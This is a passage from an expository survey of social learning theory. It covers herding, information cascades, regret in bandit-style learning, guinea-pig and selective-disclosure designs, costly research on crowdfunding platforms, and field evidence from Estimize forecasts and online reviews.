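These corrections depend on knowing the display probabilities precisely. Zhao constructs cases in which learning fails permanently even though people's beliefs about these probabilities are wrong by an arbitrarily small amount. It fails because people treat a blank as proof of a particular choice, when sometimes the choice was just not shown.

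Hearsay is similarly fragile. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, consider a listener who hears from many independent sources, each through a chain of T people. At each step, a message may get lost or flip to its opposite. If a message flips with probability 10% in either direction at each step, it is right 55.4% of the time after 10 steps and 50.6% after 20.

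If the listener knows the error rates exactly, she can still learn the truth from enough sources, but the number she needs grows exponentially with distance. In this example, it grows by a factor of about 87 for every ten extra steps, even if no messages get lost. But if she is even slightly unsure whether errors lean one way or the other, no number of sources will make her certain, and as the distance grows she ends up learning nothing. After 20 steps, the share of messages in favour of A is only 1.2 percentage points higher when A is better than when B is, and a slight tendency to exaggerate in A's favour could produce the same difference.

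Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks*, return to signals of a single fixed accuracy, where the crowd fails if everyone sees all earlier choices. In their model, people choose in a random order that everyone knows and see only the earlier choices of those they are linked to. The crowd succeeds if the expected share of correct choices tends to one as the network grows. Guo and colleagues prove that success requires an ever larger set of people with no links to one another. A network where everyone is linked to everyone else has no such set, but adding a slowly growing number of "guinea pigs", each linked to only one person, makes it succeed. If a guinea pig chooses before that person, she sees no earlier choices and follows her own signal.

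Networks that succeed under random order are also hard to break. If the expected share of mistakes is ε, the network can withstand any number of hostile changes that is small compared with 1/ε. Networks that rely on a carefully chosen order can be much more delicate. Guo and colleagues give an example that learns only while signals are less than about 79% accurate. In this network, one person's choice is based on five signals, and many others see that choice plus two signals' worth of evidence of their own. Above 79%, the five-signal choice outweighs their own evidence even when both signals contradict it, so they all copy it.

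### How fast evidence accumulates

Asymptotic learning describes the limit, and a crowd can take a very long time to get close to it. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) measures the pace by the logarithm of the public odds on the better option, which each new piece of evidence raises or lowers. If people could see one another's signals, the log-odds would grow in proportion to t, and the chance of a mistake would fall exponentially. When people see only choices, the log-odds grow more slowly than that for every distribution of signals. Their growth can come arbitrarily close to proportional, for instance t / log t, but only if strong signals are common enough.

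The reason lies in how little a conforming choice reveals. When the public log-odds are already at a high value x, another person at A adds approximately

the probability, if B were better, of a signal strong enough to overturn x

and this probability shrinks as x grows. The stronger the evidence so far, the less each new person adds to it.

For Gaussian signals with means of +1 and −1 and standard deviation σ, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues proved that the log-odds eventually grow like

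(2√2 / σ) × √(log t)

which is extraordinarily slow. With σ = 2, as in the diners' example, their updating rule gives odds of about 23:1 after 100 people in a row have gone to A, and about 260:1 after a million. Signals seen directly would add 0.5 each to the log-odds on average, so the million choices contain about as much evidence as 11 signals. At 260:1, only about one diner in five million would break away even if B were better.

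The distinction between bounded and unbounded signals therefore matters less in practice than in the theorem. A crowd whose signals have a ceiling of 1,000:1 eventually stops learning, but only once the odds reach that ceiling, so at most about one crowd in 1,000 stays wrong permanently. The Gaussian crowd is certain to find the truth eventually, but after a million unanimous choices it still has about a one in 260 chance of being wrong.

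Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also studied the time until the last mistake. For Gaussian signals this time is finite with probability one, but its expected value is infinite, because even the first mistake can come very late, after a long run of correct choices. If the probability of a signal with log-odds beyond x falls only like a power of x, the expected time is finite. For any distribution of signals, the probability of at least n switches between the options falls exponentially in n, so a very late last mistake must follow at least one long run of identical choices, right or wrong. When strong signals are frequent, a run is very unlikely to last that long and then break.

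### Counting the mistakes along the way

For a designer who adds up everybody's payoffs, the natural measure is the expected number of people who choose wrongly. If a correct choice pays 1 and a wrong one 0, this number is the regret. Learning is called efficient if it stays finite however long the line becomes. Sørensen conjectured in 1996 that learning from choices is never efficient. Rosenberg and Vieille settled the question in 2019 with a condition that Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) restate in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*. Learning is efficient if and only if

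∫₀¹ dx / F(x) < ∞

where F(x) is the probability that a person's own signal, taken alone, leaves her at most x sure that A is better. The quantity 1/F(x) is the average number of people who must arrive before somebody has a signal that strong against A. The integral is finite only if these waits do not grow too quickly as x approaches zero.

When F(x) behaves like x^α near zero, learning is efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. A larger α means that strong signals are rarer. In a rough calculation, when the log-odds are x, each conforming choice raises them by about e^(−αx). After t people the odds have therefore grown to order t^(1/α), and the next person's probability of error is of order t^(−1/α). The sum of these probabilities is finite only if α is below 1.

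The expected total number of mistakes can be infinite even when the loss per person shrinks towards zero, which is the minimum requirement on regret. This happens at α = 1, which includes the case where private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at α = 2. The expected number of mistakes among T people grows like log T at α = 1 and like the square root of T at α = 2. With bounded signals, the loss per person does not shrink towards zero, because a fixed share of crowds stays wrong forever.

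Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) proved in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that no policy for disclosing earlier choices can make learning efficient when α is 1 or more. The expected number of mistakes remains infinite whether the designer shows everything, nothing, the last few choices or a random selection. The result covers signals with the x^α shape, and they conjecture that it extends to thinner tails, which would include Gaussian signals.

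This failure comes from people's incentives. A designer who could dictate how people respond to their signals could achieve efficient learning for every α, by making people follow strong contrary signals somewhat more often than is good for them. But people who receive precise information about earlier choices rationally rely on it, so their own choices reveal little. If the information is vague, their choices reveal more, but they also make more mistakes. Brandl and colleagues show that no balance between these effects keeps the total number of mistakes finite. Hiding some choices may still reduce the number of mistakes.

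Payments loosen the constraint. To make learning efficient, the designer must keep offering subsidies close to the full value of a correct choice to infinitely many people, so the total offered is infinite. But the designer can make the expected total payout as small as they like, because the subsidies go only to people who choose the unpopular option when the evidence against it is already strong, and very few people do.

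A mild error of judgement can achieve the same thing on its own. Arieli and colleagues showed that learning becomes efficient if people regard everyone else's signals as slightly less informative than they are, and this attitude is common knowledge. Such people see less evidence in a long run of identical choices and break away from it more often. The laboratory participants who relied too often on their own draws erred in the same direction.

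| Condition | Does the crowd learn? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody sees all earlier signals | Yes | Chance of error falls exponentially |
| All choices visible, bounded signals, same tastes | No | Expected mistakes grow in proportion to T |
| All choices visible, F(x) like x^α with α < 1 | Yes | Expected mistakes stay finite |
| All choices visible, F(x) like x^α with α ≥ 1 | Yes | Expected mistakes infinite; like log T at α = 1 |
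| All choices visible, Gaussian signals | Yes | Log-odds grow like √(log t); expected mistakes infinite |
| Some choices visible, expanding observations, unbounded signals | Yes | Between a power of t and logarithmic in two simple networks |
| Choices filtered by option, unbounded signals | Yes, if Zhao's condition holds and people know the filter; small errors about it can prevent learning | Depends on filter and signals |
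| Messages relayed through T people | Yes, if the listener knows the error rates exactly | Sources needed grow exponentially with T |
| Random order, signals of one fixed accuracy | No, if everyone sees everyone; yes, with enough guinea pigs | Depends on the network |

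## Hiding earlier choices so that new ones carry information

A crowd whose signals are all equally accurate can succeed if enough of its members choose without seeing anyone else's choice. In a network, people end up in this position by chance, but a designer who controls the record of choices can put them there. The designer lets an early group choose without seeing one another's choices, then publishes them. This requires no deception and asks nobody to act against their own interest. A person who sees no earlier choices does best by following her own signal, so her choice reveals it.

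Suppose 21 diners choose in isolation and each has a signal of accuracy 0.7. Their majority is right 97% of the time, compared with about 84% for a cascade in an ordinary line. The 22nd diner has evidence from 21 signals and normally follows the majority. If the group has split 11 to 10, she and the people after her keep using their own signals until one restaurant leads by two. These extra signals raise the crowd's eventual chance of being right to 98%. The designer only needs to publish the totals, because every isolated choice is equally informative.

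Isolation doesn't work if people start with a strong common opinion. With a prior of 75% for A, a single signal for B is too weak to change anyone's mind. All 21 diners would go to A, so their choices would reveal nothing about their signals.

### How many people to isolate

Isolation makes the first diners less accurate. The first 21 would make 17.2 correct choices on average in an open line, but they make 14.7 in isolation. Each later diner is about 13 percentage points more likely to be right than in an open line, so it takes about 20 more people to make up for the loss. Isolating 21 people out of 30 would therefore lower the expected number of correct choices.

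Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, evaluates forcing some people, called guinea pigs, to decide early, both for a planner who cares about welfare and for a firm whose product may be valuable or worthless. The planner's and the firm's interests may differ, since a firm with a worthless product gains nothing from a well-informed crowd.

A designer who wants to maximize the number of correct choices faces a tradeoff in choosing how many guinea pigs to use. Once the group is large, adding another pair loses about 0.6 correct choices but lowers everyone else's risk of a wrong cascade. That reduction in risk shrinks roughly geometrically with each added pair. With signals of accuracy 0.7, the best group sizes are as follows.

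| People in total | Best number to isolate | Expected mistakes with isolation | Expected mistakes in an open line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 to 17 | 7 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 15 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 22 | 1,552 |

A tenfold larger population needs only about two dozen more guinea pigs. Expected mistakes therefore grow like log T, whereas they grow in proportion to T when everyone sees every choice. The designer needs a rough idea of how many people will come. The guinea pigs must also have no other way to see each other's choices, which is easier to arrange on a website than on a street with two restaurants.

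### When private evidence is costly

If signals are free, a designer who can talk to people does not need guinea pigs. The designer can ask each newcomer for her signal before showing her the record. She has no reason to lie, and she benefits from everybody's evidence. Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Crowd Learning without Herding*, note that this achieves the first best. Their main subject is the harder case in which signals are not free, as when an investor on a crowdfunding platform has to spend time studying a project. They later published the work as *The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly* (2021).

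In their model, the right choice pays 1 and the wrong one 0. Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or flawed, so that backing it is right if it is sound and declining is right if it is flawed. Research costs 0.05. It finds a flaw half the time if there is one, and it never raises a false alarm. An investor who thinks the project is sound with probability m gets m on average by backing it without research. If she does the research and follows it, she gets

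m + (1 − m) × 0.5 − 0.05

so research is worthwhile only while m is at most 0.9. (Below about 0.37 she would simply decline.) The designer sees whether each investor backs the project but not whether she did any research or how the project turned out.

Under full disclosure, the first investor does the research. If she backs the project, the odds that it is sound double from 1:1 to 2:1, and they double again with each further investor who researches and backs it. After four, the odds are 16:1, or 94%, so the fifth investor and everyone after her back the project without spending 0.05 on research. A flawed project gets past all four researchers with probability 1/16.

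The designer would like more research, because each extra signal helps everybody who comes later. If each person's payoff counts 1% less than the previous person's, the first-best policy is for ten people to do research, stopping early if one of them finds a flaw. But a designer who announces any flaw immediately cannot get ten people to do research just by asking. The fifth investor would know that nobody had found a flaw, since otherwise the designer would have told her to decline. She would put the probability that the project is sound at 94% and ignore the request.

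Glazer and colleagues show that the best policy has three phases. In the example, they work like this:

1. For the first four investors, the designer reveals everything. Each of them wants to do research if nobody has found a flaw and to decline if somebody has, and the designer wants the same.
2. From the fifth to the ninth, the designer asks for research whenever nobody has found a flaw. If somebody has, the designer usually recommends declining, but sometimes asks for research anyway, with a probability that rises from 5% for the fifth investor to 11% for the ninth. Investors know this rule. A request for research therefore leaves them exactly 90% confident in the project, and they are just willing to comply.
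3. From the tenth onwards, the designer reveals the verdict. Everyone declines if anybody has found a flaw and otherwise backs the project, without further research.

| Policy | People who do research if nobody finds a flaw | Chance that a flawed project passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 4 | 6.3% |
| Best policy investors will follow | 9 | 0.2% |
| First best | 10 | 0.1% |

In the second phase, the investors who lose out are those the designer asks to examine a project already known to be flawed. Each pays for the research and has a 50% chance of backing the project anyway, so her expected payoff is 0.45 instead of the 1 she would have received from an honest recommendation. In the example, about 0.2 investors on average are misled in this way, at a total cost of 0.12. The more confident the designer becomes that the project is sound, the more often requests to examine it must be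 false to keep investors willing, so the designer stops sooner than in the first best. This is efficient on average, but a real platform would struggle to defend it to an investor who lost money.

The designer can get the same result with public announcements. If three clean choices brought investors to exactly 90%, the designer would publish those three, hide everything after them until the ninth person had chosen, and then announce the verdict. They bring investors only to 89%, so the designer adds a little information. If the fourth investor finds a flaw, the designer announces it with probability 2/9 and otherwise keeps quiet about it. People in the second phase again cannot see one another's choices, but this group comes in the middle of the line, where the visible record would otherwise have made research look unnecessary.

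The first best fails here because research can expose a flaw but can't prove there is none. Glazer and colleagues show that people would follow the first-best recommendations if the two options were equally likely to be right and research were equally reliable either way, because a request for research would then give them no clue about which option is right.

How people free-ride also affects what the designer should hide. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, study people who can put off investing in a new technology until others have tried it. In this setting, the best policy reveals bad news openly and delays good news, which makes waiting less attractive.

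### Blurring the record or charging for it

A designer could also leave the record visible but make it less reliable. In the simple model, this makes the crowd wrong more often. Suppose a site misreports a random quarter of the choices and everybody knows it. At a signal accuracy of 0.7, each reported choice then points to the better restaurant only 60% of the time. Diners keep using their own signals until one restaurant leads by three reported choices instead of two, but the crowd ends up wrong 23% of the time, up from 15.5%. This is because people still stop using their own signals as soon as the record outweighs one signal, and the less reliable record contains less evidence at that point. Glazer and colleagues' policy also blurs what people see in the second phase, but the designer keeps an accurate record and uses it for everyone who comes later.

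Charging for the record raises the question of what it is worth. Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of History in Social Learning*, define the value of history as the gain in expected payoff from seeing earlier choices as well as one's own signal. They prove that it is highest when each signal is either conclusive or empty. Suppose each diner has a 40% chance of knowing for certain which restaurant is better and otherwise knows nothing. Alone, she is right 70% of the time, the same as with an ordinary signal of accuracy 0.7. But history now brings late diners close to 100%, because anybody who knows the truth ignores a mistaken crowd, and everyone behind her can tell why she did. If ε is the probability of an empty signal, history raises the chance that person i is right by

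(ε − εⁱ) / 2

since she is left guessing only if all i signals so far, including her own, were empty.

Sato and Shimizu then consider a monopolist who sells access to the record, as Bloomberg does with investors' past actions. The seller charges each buyer exactly what the record is worth to her, and everybody buys. Herding continues because buyers see the same choices they would see if the record were open to everyone. A higher price would stop some people from buying, but they could not serve as guinea pigs because the record in this model contains only buyers' choices.

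The seller gains most when buyers have little information of their own. If the seller could choose the quality of buyers' private signals, and valued each sale 1% less than the one before, 91% of those signals would carry no information. Without the record, buyers would then be right only 55% of the time, and the seller would collect the whole gain from the record. Sato and Shimizu find that this seller provides less information than is best for society.

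### Hidden and visible forecasts on Estimize

The best field evidence on hiding other people's judgments comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Until late 2015, users could open a page showing the current average forecast and every individual forecast before making their own. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used the site's activity logs to see who had opened that page. Their main sample has 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements. Individual forecasts were slightly more accurate, by about 0.7 cents per share, when users had looked at the page. But for 59% of the announcements, the average forecast of those who had not looked was closer to the truth than the average of those who had.

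An identity explains how both can be true:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − spread of their forecasts around the average

Looking at the page reduced individual errors, but it reduced the spread even more.

Users who know little may be more likely to look at others' forecasts, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, randomly chosen users saw a page without other users' forecasts, though it still showed the average forecast from Wall Street analysts. The researchers paired each blind forecast with the closest one in time from a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs. Individual blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about 0.2 cents, but their average was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but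 a plain binomial test gives about 0.02, which is reasonable but far from overwhelming evidence.

Blind users saw the full page as soon as they had submitted a forecast and could then revise it. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the original forecasts beat the average of the revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once. But hiding the forecasts did not reduce the total error across the 13 stocks, because the two losses added up to 3.2 cents per share, as much as the ten wins. Most of that loss came from one stock.

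Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone at first, starting in November 2015. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's for 57% of the stocks in the comparison before the experiment and 64% after the switch. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the share rose less, from 62% to 67%. There was no control group, so other changes on the site may have contributed, although the comparison with Wall Street should remove the effect of anything that made earnings easier to predict in general.

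The site now works much like Glazer and colleagues' solution for free signals. It collects each person's own judgment before showing them everyone else's, so nobody has to go without social information for the group's sake. The order matters less when the aim is good individual forecasts, since Da and Huang found that these were better when people could see others' forecasts. But seeing forecasts from the site's most influential members made users rely less on their own information, even though those members were no more accurate than the rest.

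### Where seeing others helped

In Frey and van de Rijt's experiments, a visible tally of earlier answers made majorities less accurate on most questions, but it helped on the five of 30 laboratory questions that most people got wrong on their own. Hiding the tally would be a mistake on questions like these. According to the appendix to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, 14 of 40 majorities on the five questions were right without the tally and 23 of 40 with it. Individual answers also improved, from 41% correct to 57%. This surprised the researchers, whose model predicted that people would copy the prevailing mistake and do worse. They suggest that a few early votes for the correct answer led others to notice what they had missed.

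The evidence for this benefit is weak. The difference in majorities could be due to chance (p = 0.075), and online groups of 15 did no better with the tally than without it. The clearest improvement was in the online groups of 100, but even there most majorities on such questions were wrong. The experiments were designed to study questions that people usually get right, so they included few misleading ones. A designer also rarely knows in advance which questions will mislead most people.

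The tally had more influence as votes accumulated. When the share of correct earlier answers was ten percentage points higher, the next person's odds of answering correctly were about 27% higher among the first 50 people in a group of 100 and about 45% higher among the last 50. An early mistake that persisted through the first 50 answers was therefore harder to correct afterward.

Social influence can also help when it comes after an independent judgment. Frey and van de Rijt cite earlier experiments in which people voted on their own, saw everyone's votes and could then change theirs. This made majorities more accurate. A simulation study, *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom under Voting*, argues that the harm social influence does to averages of numerical estimates need not carry over to votes between separate options.

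## Showing people past outcomes, in full or in part

Hiding earlier choices helps when people have private signals that their choices can reveal. When nobody has a private signal, people can learn only from how earlier choices turned out. Under full disclosure, every newcomer sees all past choices and payoffs. This gives each person the best available basis for her own choice, but the crowd may never try the better option.

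### An option that nobody tries

This section uses the earlier example of two options with fixed payoffs. Option 1 pays an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The two payoffs are independent.

The first person takes option 1, which has the higher prior mean (0.5 against 0.4). If she gets more than 0.4, which happens 60% of the time, everyone after her also takes option 1 and nobody ever tries option 2. If she gets less than 0.4, the second person tries option 2, and from then on everyone knows which option is better.

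When the crowd is stuck on option 1, each person gets 0.7 on average, and there is a 40% chance that option 2 would have given them 1. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072 per person, or about 72 for a crowd of 1,000, compared with the total loss of 0.3 calculated earlier for a designer who can give orders.

Adding more untried options does not solve the problem. With ten independent copies of option 2, the chance that at least one yields 1 is 99.4%. But each copy still looks worth only 0.4, so 60% of crowds would try none of them.

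### A lower bound for any prior

A similar failure occurs with other priors and with noisy payoffs. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the unknown average payoffs of the two options, both between 0 and 1, and let option 1 have the higher prior mean. Slivkins proves that under full disclosure

Pr(nobody ever tries option 2) ≥ E[μ₁] − E[μ₂]

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, credit the proof to Mark Sellke. It follows the lead that option 1 appears to have when person t arrives:

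Z_t = E[μ₁ − μ₂ | all choices and payoffs before person t]

Person t takes option 2 only if Z_t is zero or negative. Z_t is a martingale, like the public belief in a crowd that watches choices.

Let τ be the position of the first person who takes option 2, or T + 1 if none of the T people does. By a standard result called the optional stopping theorem, the expected lead at τ equals the lead at the start:

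E[Z_τ] = E[μ₁] − E[μ₂]

The left-hand side is an average over crowds that try option 2 and crowds that never do:

E[Z_τ] = Pr(tried) × E[Z_τ | tried] + Pr(never tried) × E[Z_τ | never tried]

The first term cannot be positive, because anyone who tries option 2 sees no lead for option 1. The lead in the second term is at most 1, so the sum is at most Pr(never tried), which proves the bound.

In the running example, the two terms are 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.08 and 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.18. They add up to 0.1, the lead at the start. So the theorem guarantees only that the failure probability is at least 10%, while the true figure is 60%. The bound is loose because it allows for a lead of 1 in crowds that never try option 2, but the actual lead in those crowds averages 0.3.

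Leaving option 2 untried increases regret only if option 2 is better. When the two payoffs are independent, whether anybody tries option 2 depends only on how option 1 turned out, so option 2 is just as likely to be excellent in the crowds that ignore it as in the crowds that try it. If it has some chance of beating option 1 by a clear margin in the crowds that ignore it, a fixed share of crowds loses a fixed amount per person, and regret grows in proportion to T. Regret need not grow this way when the payoffs are correlated. If option 2's payoff were always 0.1 lower than option 1's, nobody would try option 2 and nobody would lose anything. Banihashem and colleagues show that regret still grows in proportion to T under correlated priors if every combination of average payoffs has at least some minimum probability density.

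Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, and the rule of always choosing what currently looks best the greedy algorithm. A crowd under full disclosure follows that algorithm. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when it succeeds if people know in advance how the options' payoffs are related. Roughly, learning the true average payoff of an inferior option must be enough to prove that another option is better. Suppose everyone knows that one restaurant satisfies 60% of diners and the other 40%, but not which is which. A crowd at the worse restaurant will eventually notice that only 40% are satisfied, and leave. The greedy algorithm therefore works only on easy problems, where almost any other rule would succeed too.

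### People who go by average ratings

Many people pick the option with the best average rating instead of starting from a prior. Banihashem and colleagues study such people in a model where every experience is either good or bad and each option starts with N₀ reviews. Suppose the better restaurant satisfies 60% of diners, the other satisfies 50%, and each starts with one review. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better restaurant's review is bad and the other's is good. The better restaurant then has an average of zero, and the other's average always stays above zero because of its first good review, so nobody ever visits the better one.

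Starting with more reviews only slowly reduces the chance that nobody ever picks the better option. If the options differ in quality by less than about 1/√N₀, where N₀ is the number of initial reviews, this chance falls no faster than 1/√N₀, so a hundred times as many reviews may reduce it only tenfold. For nobody to pick the better option, an ordinary sampling error must first put its early average slightly below the other option's true quality. The other option's running average must then never drop to that early average, and the chance of this is roughly proportional to the size of the initial shortfall, which is about 1/√N₀.

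Optimism about options with few reviews can prevent the failure, but pessimism does not. Suppose people add √(η/n) to the average of an option with n reviews. At η = 0.25, this bonus is 0.25 for an option with four reviews and 0.05 for one with a hundred, which makes the less familiar option more attractive. Banihashem and colleagues show that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as η grows, but for any fixed η, regret still grows in proportion to T. If η grows like log T, regret grows only like log T, the best possible rate. Only a small, fixed share of the population needs to be this optimistic, because everyone else can learn from what those people find. Stubborn people similarly give others something to learn from when a crowd is at risk of a cascade.

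### When people differ enough

People with unusual tastes may try an option that most others avoid, without any wish to experiment. In the running example, suppose one person in ten enjoys option 2 by 0.7 more than the others do, and everybody knows to subtract this from her report. Such a person takes option 2 whatever option 1 pays, because 0.4 + 0.7 is more than 1. The crowd then learns what option 2 pays after about ten people on average. If the extra enjoyment were only 0.3, nobody would try option 2 when option 1 paid more than 0.7, and 30% of crowds would still never learn what option 2 pays.

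Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, gave conditions under which such differences make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Each person has a list of characteristics x, which the record includes. Option i pays her x·βᵢ plus noise, where βᵢ lists the unknown effects of these characteristics. With two options, the regret of greedy choice then grows only like log T, which no algorithm can improve on. The theorem assumes that people are independent draws from one population, that characteristics and effects are bounded, and that few people are nearly indifferent between the options. It also needs a condition called covariate diversity. For some λ₀ > 0 and every possible u,

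smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ · 1{x·u ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Here u stands for the estimated difference between β₁ and β₂, so the braces pick out the people who would choose option 1. Whatever the current estimates are, these people must differ from one another enough to reveal the effect of every characteristic.

Suppose diners differ in a single characteristic, spread evenly from −1 (prefers quiet) to 1 (prefers lively), and a restaurant's payoff to a diner is proportional to it. Covariate diversity then holds with λ₀ = 1/6, because half the diners choose each restaurant whenever the estimates differ. But it fails if restaurants can also differ in food quality, which matters equally to everyone. If people believe the food at one restaurant is terrible, nobody goes there, whatever their taste for noise. Covariate diversity therefore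 rules out the situation that causes full disclosure to fail, where one option looks worse to everybody.

Bastani and colleagues show only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability when there are more than two options or no covariate diversity. They propose starting with greedy choice and exploring deliberately only when the data show that an option's users are too similar to reveal its payoffs. At that point, a designer who relies on volunteers would still need a way to get them to explore.

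In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (2018), Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues show that greedy choice does well even when an adversary chooses people's characteristics, as long as a little random noise is then added to them. If each option has its own unknown effects, greedy choice also needs a "warm start", an initial batch of data on every option, so somebody must already have done some exploring. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) improves on this result by showing that, when the diversity conditions hold, greedy choice almost matches the lowest regret that any algorithm can achieve on the same problem, averaged over the prior.

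Bastani and colleagues also cite evidence from real data, a 2018 study by Bietti and others that compared algorithms on 524 public datasets from medicine, language and other fields. Greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them. That suggests useful diversity is common, though the count does not show how much worse greedy choice did on the others.

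### Reviews by people whose tastes are private

Readers of online reviews usually don't know the reviewers' tastes. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, model a product whose quality Q is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A customer who buys it at price p gets

θ + ζ + Q − p

where θ is the part of her taste that she knows beforehand and ζ is the part that she discovers only by using the product.

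For example, suppose the price is 0.9, θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ζ is spread evenly from −1.25 to 1.25. A customer who thinks quality is high with probability q buys if θ + q is at least 0.9. Every buyer leaves a "like" if her payoff is positive and a "dislike" otherwise.

| Customers' belief that quality is high | Share who buy | Likes among buyers if quality is low | Likes among buyers if quality is high |
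|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 42% | 82% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

When the product has a poor reputation, only the customers who like it most buy it, and they are easier to please. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the selection effect, and it makes bad products in particular look better than they are. If all customers had to buy this product, only 34% would like it when quality is low. Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who took the average review at face value ended up overestimating quality.

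A reader who sees the full history in order can correct for this by working out what each buyer believed at the time. A like from a customer who gave high quality a 50% chance multiplies the odds on high quality by about 1.95, and a like from one who gave it a 10% chance multiplies them by 1.8. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such readers learn the true quality exponentially fast. This is much faster than in most crowds that see only choices, because a review reflects the reviewer's own experience and not just what she had heard. The speed depends on how much reviews of a good product differ from reviews of a bad one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

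If the site publishes only summary statistics, such as the share of likes, readers cannot fully correct for the selection effect, and learning requires stronger assumptions. But readers can learn faster from summaries than from the full history, because what people see also affects who buys.

The result also depends on customers having different tastes. If everybody had θ = 0.3, a customer would buy only if she thought the chance of high quality was at least 60%. If customers initially put that chance at 50%, nobody would buy, so no review would ever appear.

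### Showing each person an unbiased part of the record

When people are too similar to try different options on their own, a designer can rely on chance. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the designer shows each person only part of the record of past outcomes. Some people happen to see a run of bad outcomes for the popular option, so they try another one.

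Suppose restaurant A satisfies 50% of its visitors and restaurant B satisfies 60%. Diners start at A. They guess that B satisfies only a third of its visitors, and they switch once they see at least two reports on A with an average below one third. Under full disclosure, 54% of crowds never try B. If the first two diners have bad meals, the third goes to B, but once A has a few good reports, its average is unlikely ever to fall below one third.

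The simplest scheme has two levels. The designer splits the early arrivals into many small groups, and each person sees all the reports from earlier members of her own group and nothing else. Everyone who arrives later sees the whole record.

With groups of three, the first two diners go to A. If both have a bad meal, which happens with probability 25%, the third tries B. Four hundred groups, or 1,200 people, produce about 100 visits to B. B then has the higher average with a probability of about 97%. In a population of 100,000, expected regret is roughly 360 good meals, compared with at least 5,400 under full disclosure.

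Using more groups increases regret at first but makes later choices more accurate. With G groups, the first level adds regret proportional to G, and each later person adds at most about 1/√G. For T people, the total is at most about G + T/√G, which is smallest when G is of order T^(2/3). Regret is then also of order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor.

The two-level scheme does the same amount of exploration whether the options are nearly equal or very different. Immorlica and colleagues improve on it by adding a middle level of people who each see the reports from one bundle of small groups. If one option is much better, every bundle shows this, and everyone in the middle level chooses it. If the options are close, some bundles favour one by chance and some the other, so people in the middle level try both. The designer gets extra exploration only when it is needed, even though who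 sees what is fixed in advance. With L levels, regret is of order T to the power 2^(L−1)/(2^L − 1), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Policy | Growth of regret | At T = 1,000,000, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | T | 1,000,000 |
| Two levels | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Three levels | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| About log log T levels | √T | 1,000 |

The last rate is the best that any algorithm can guarantee, even one that dictates everyone's choices. But these rates apply to enormous crowds. The three-level proof uses groups so large that the middle level alone would contain more people than the whole population unless that population exceeded 10²³. These sizes are convenient for the proof, and a real platform would have to find its own by experiment. The two-level scheme is much easier to use at a realistic scale.

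### What people have to understand

A bare recommendation works in theory only if people know the designer's policy, share the designer's prior and can work out what the recommendation implies. Selective disclosure requires much less of them. The designer decides whose reports each person will see before any of those reports exist, so it cannot select reports by their content. Anyone who sees a person's report also sees everything that person saw, so the choices they see were not based on evidence hidden from them. People can therefore take the data at face value without knowing the rest of the scheme.

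People also don't have to be Bayesian or share the same beliefs. Immorlica and colleagues assume that people choose the option with the highest estimated payoff. Once somebody has seen enough reports on an option, her estimate must lie within 1/(16√n) of the average of the n reports she sees. For an option with no reports, her estimate must be at least one third. Within these limits people can be optimistic, pessimistic or inconsistent, but with 100 reports an estimate may differ from the average by only 0.006, about an eighth of the usual sampling error. The proofs also assume that each option's average payoff lies between one third and two thirds.

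Strong initial opinions make the scheme inefficient. If diners stayed at A until they had seen 20 reports, groups would need 21 members, and only 5.8% of groups would send somebody to B. Each visit to B would then take about 30 times as many people as before. Immorlica and colleagues also found in simulations that the scheme's efficiency was acceptable when initial beliefs were weak but fell quickly as they became stronger.

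The groups must also be separate. If everybody can see the experiences of the same few early arrivals, the whole crowd may herd on the worse option. Isolating every early arrival works well when people have private signals, but it would fail here because all of them would go to A without any reports to discourage them. A group that then saw all their reports would know A's average too precisely to be put off by two bad meals.

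Friends in different groups may notice that they see different ratings for the same restaurant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest putting people who know each other in the same group, and expect the differences to become small as the visible record grows.

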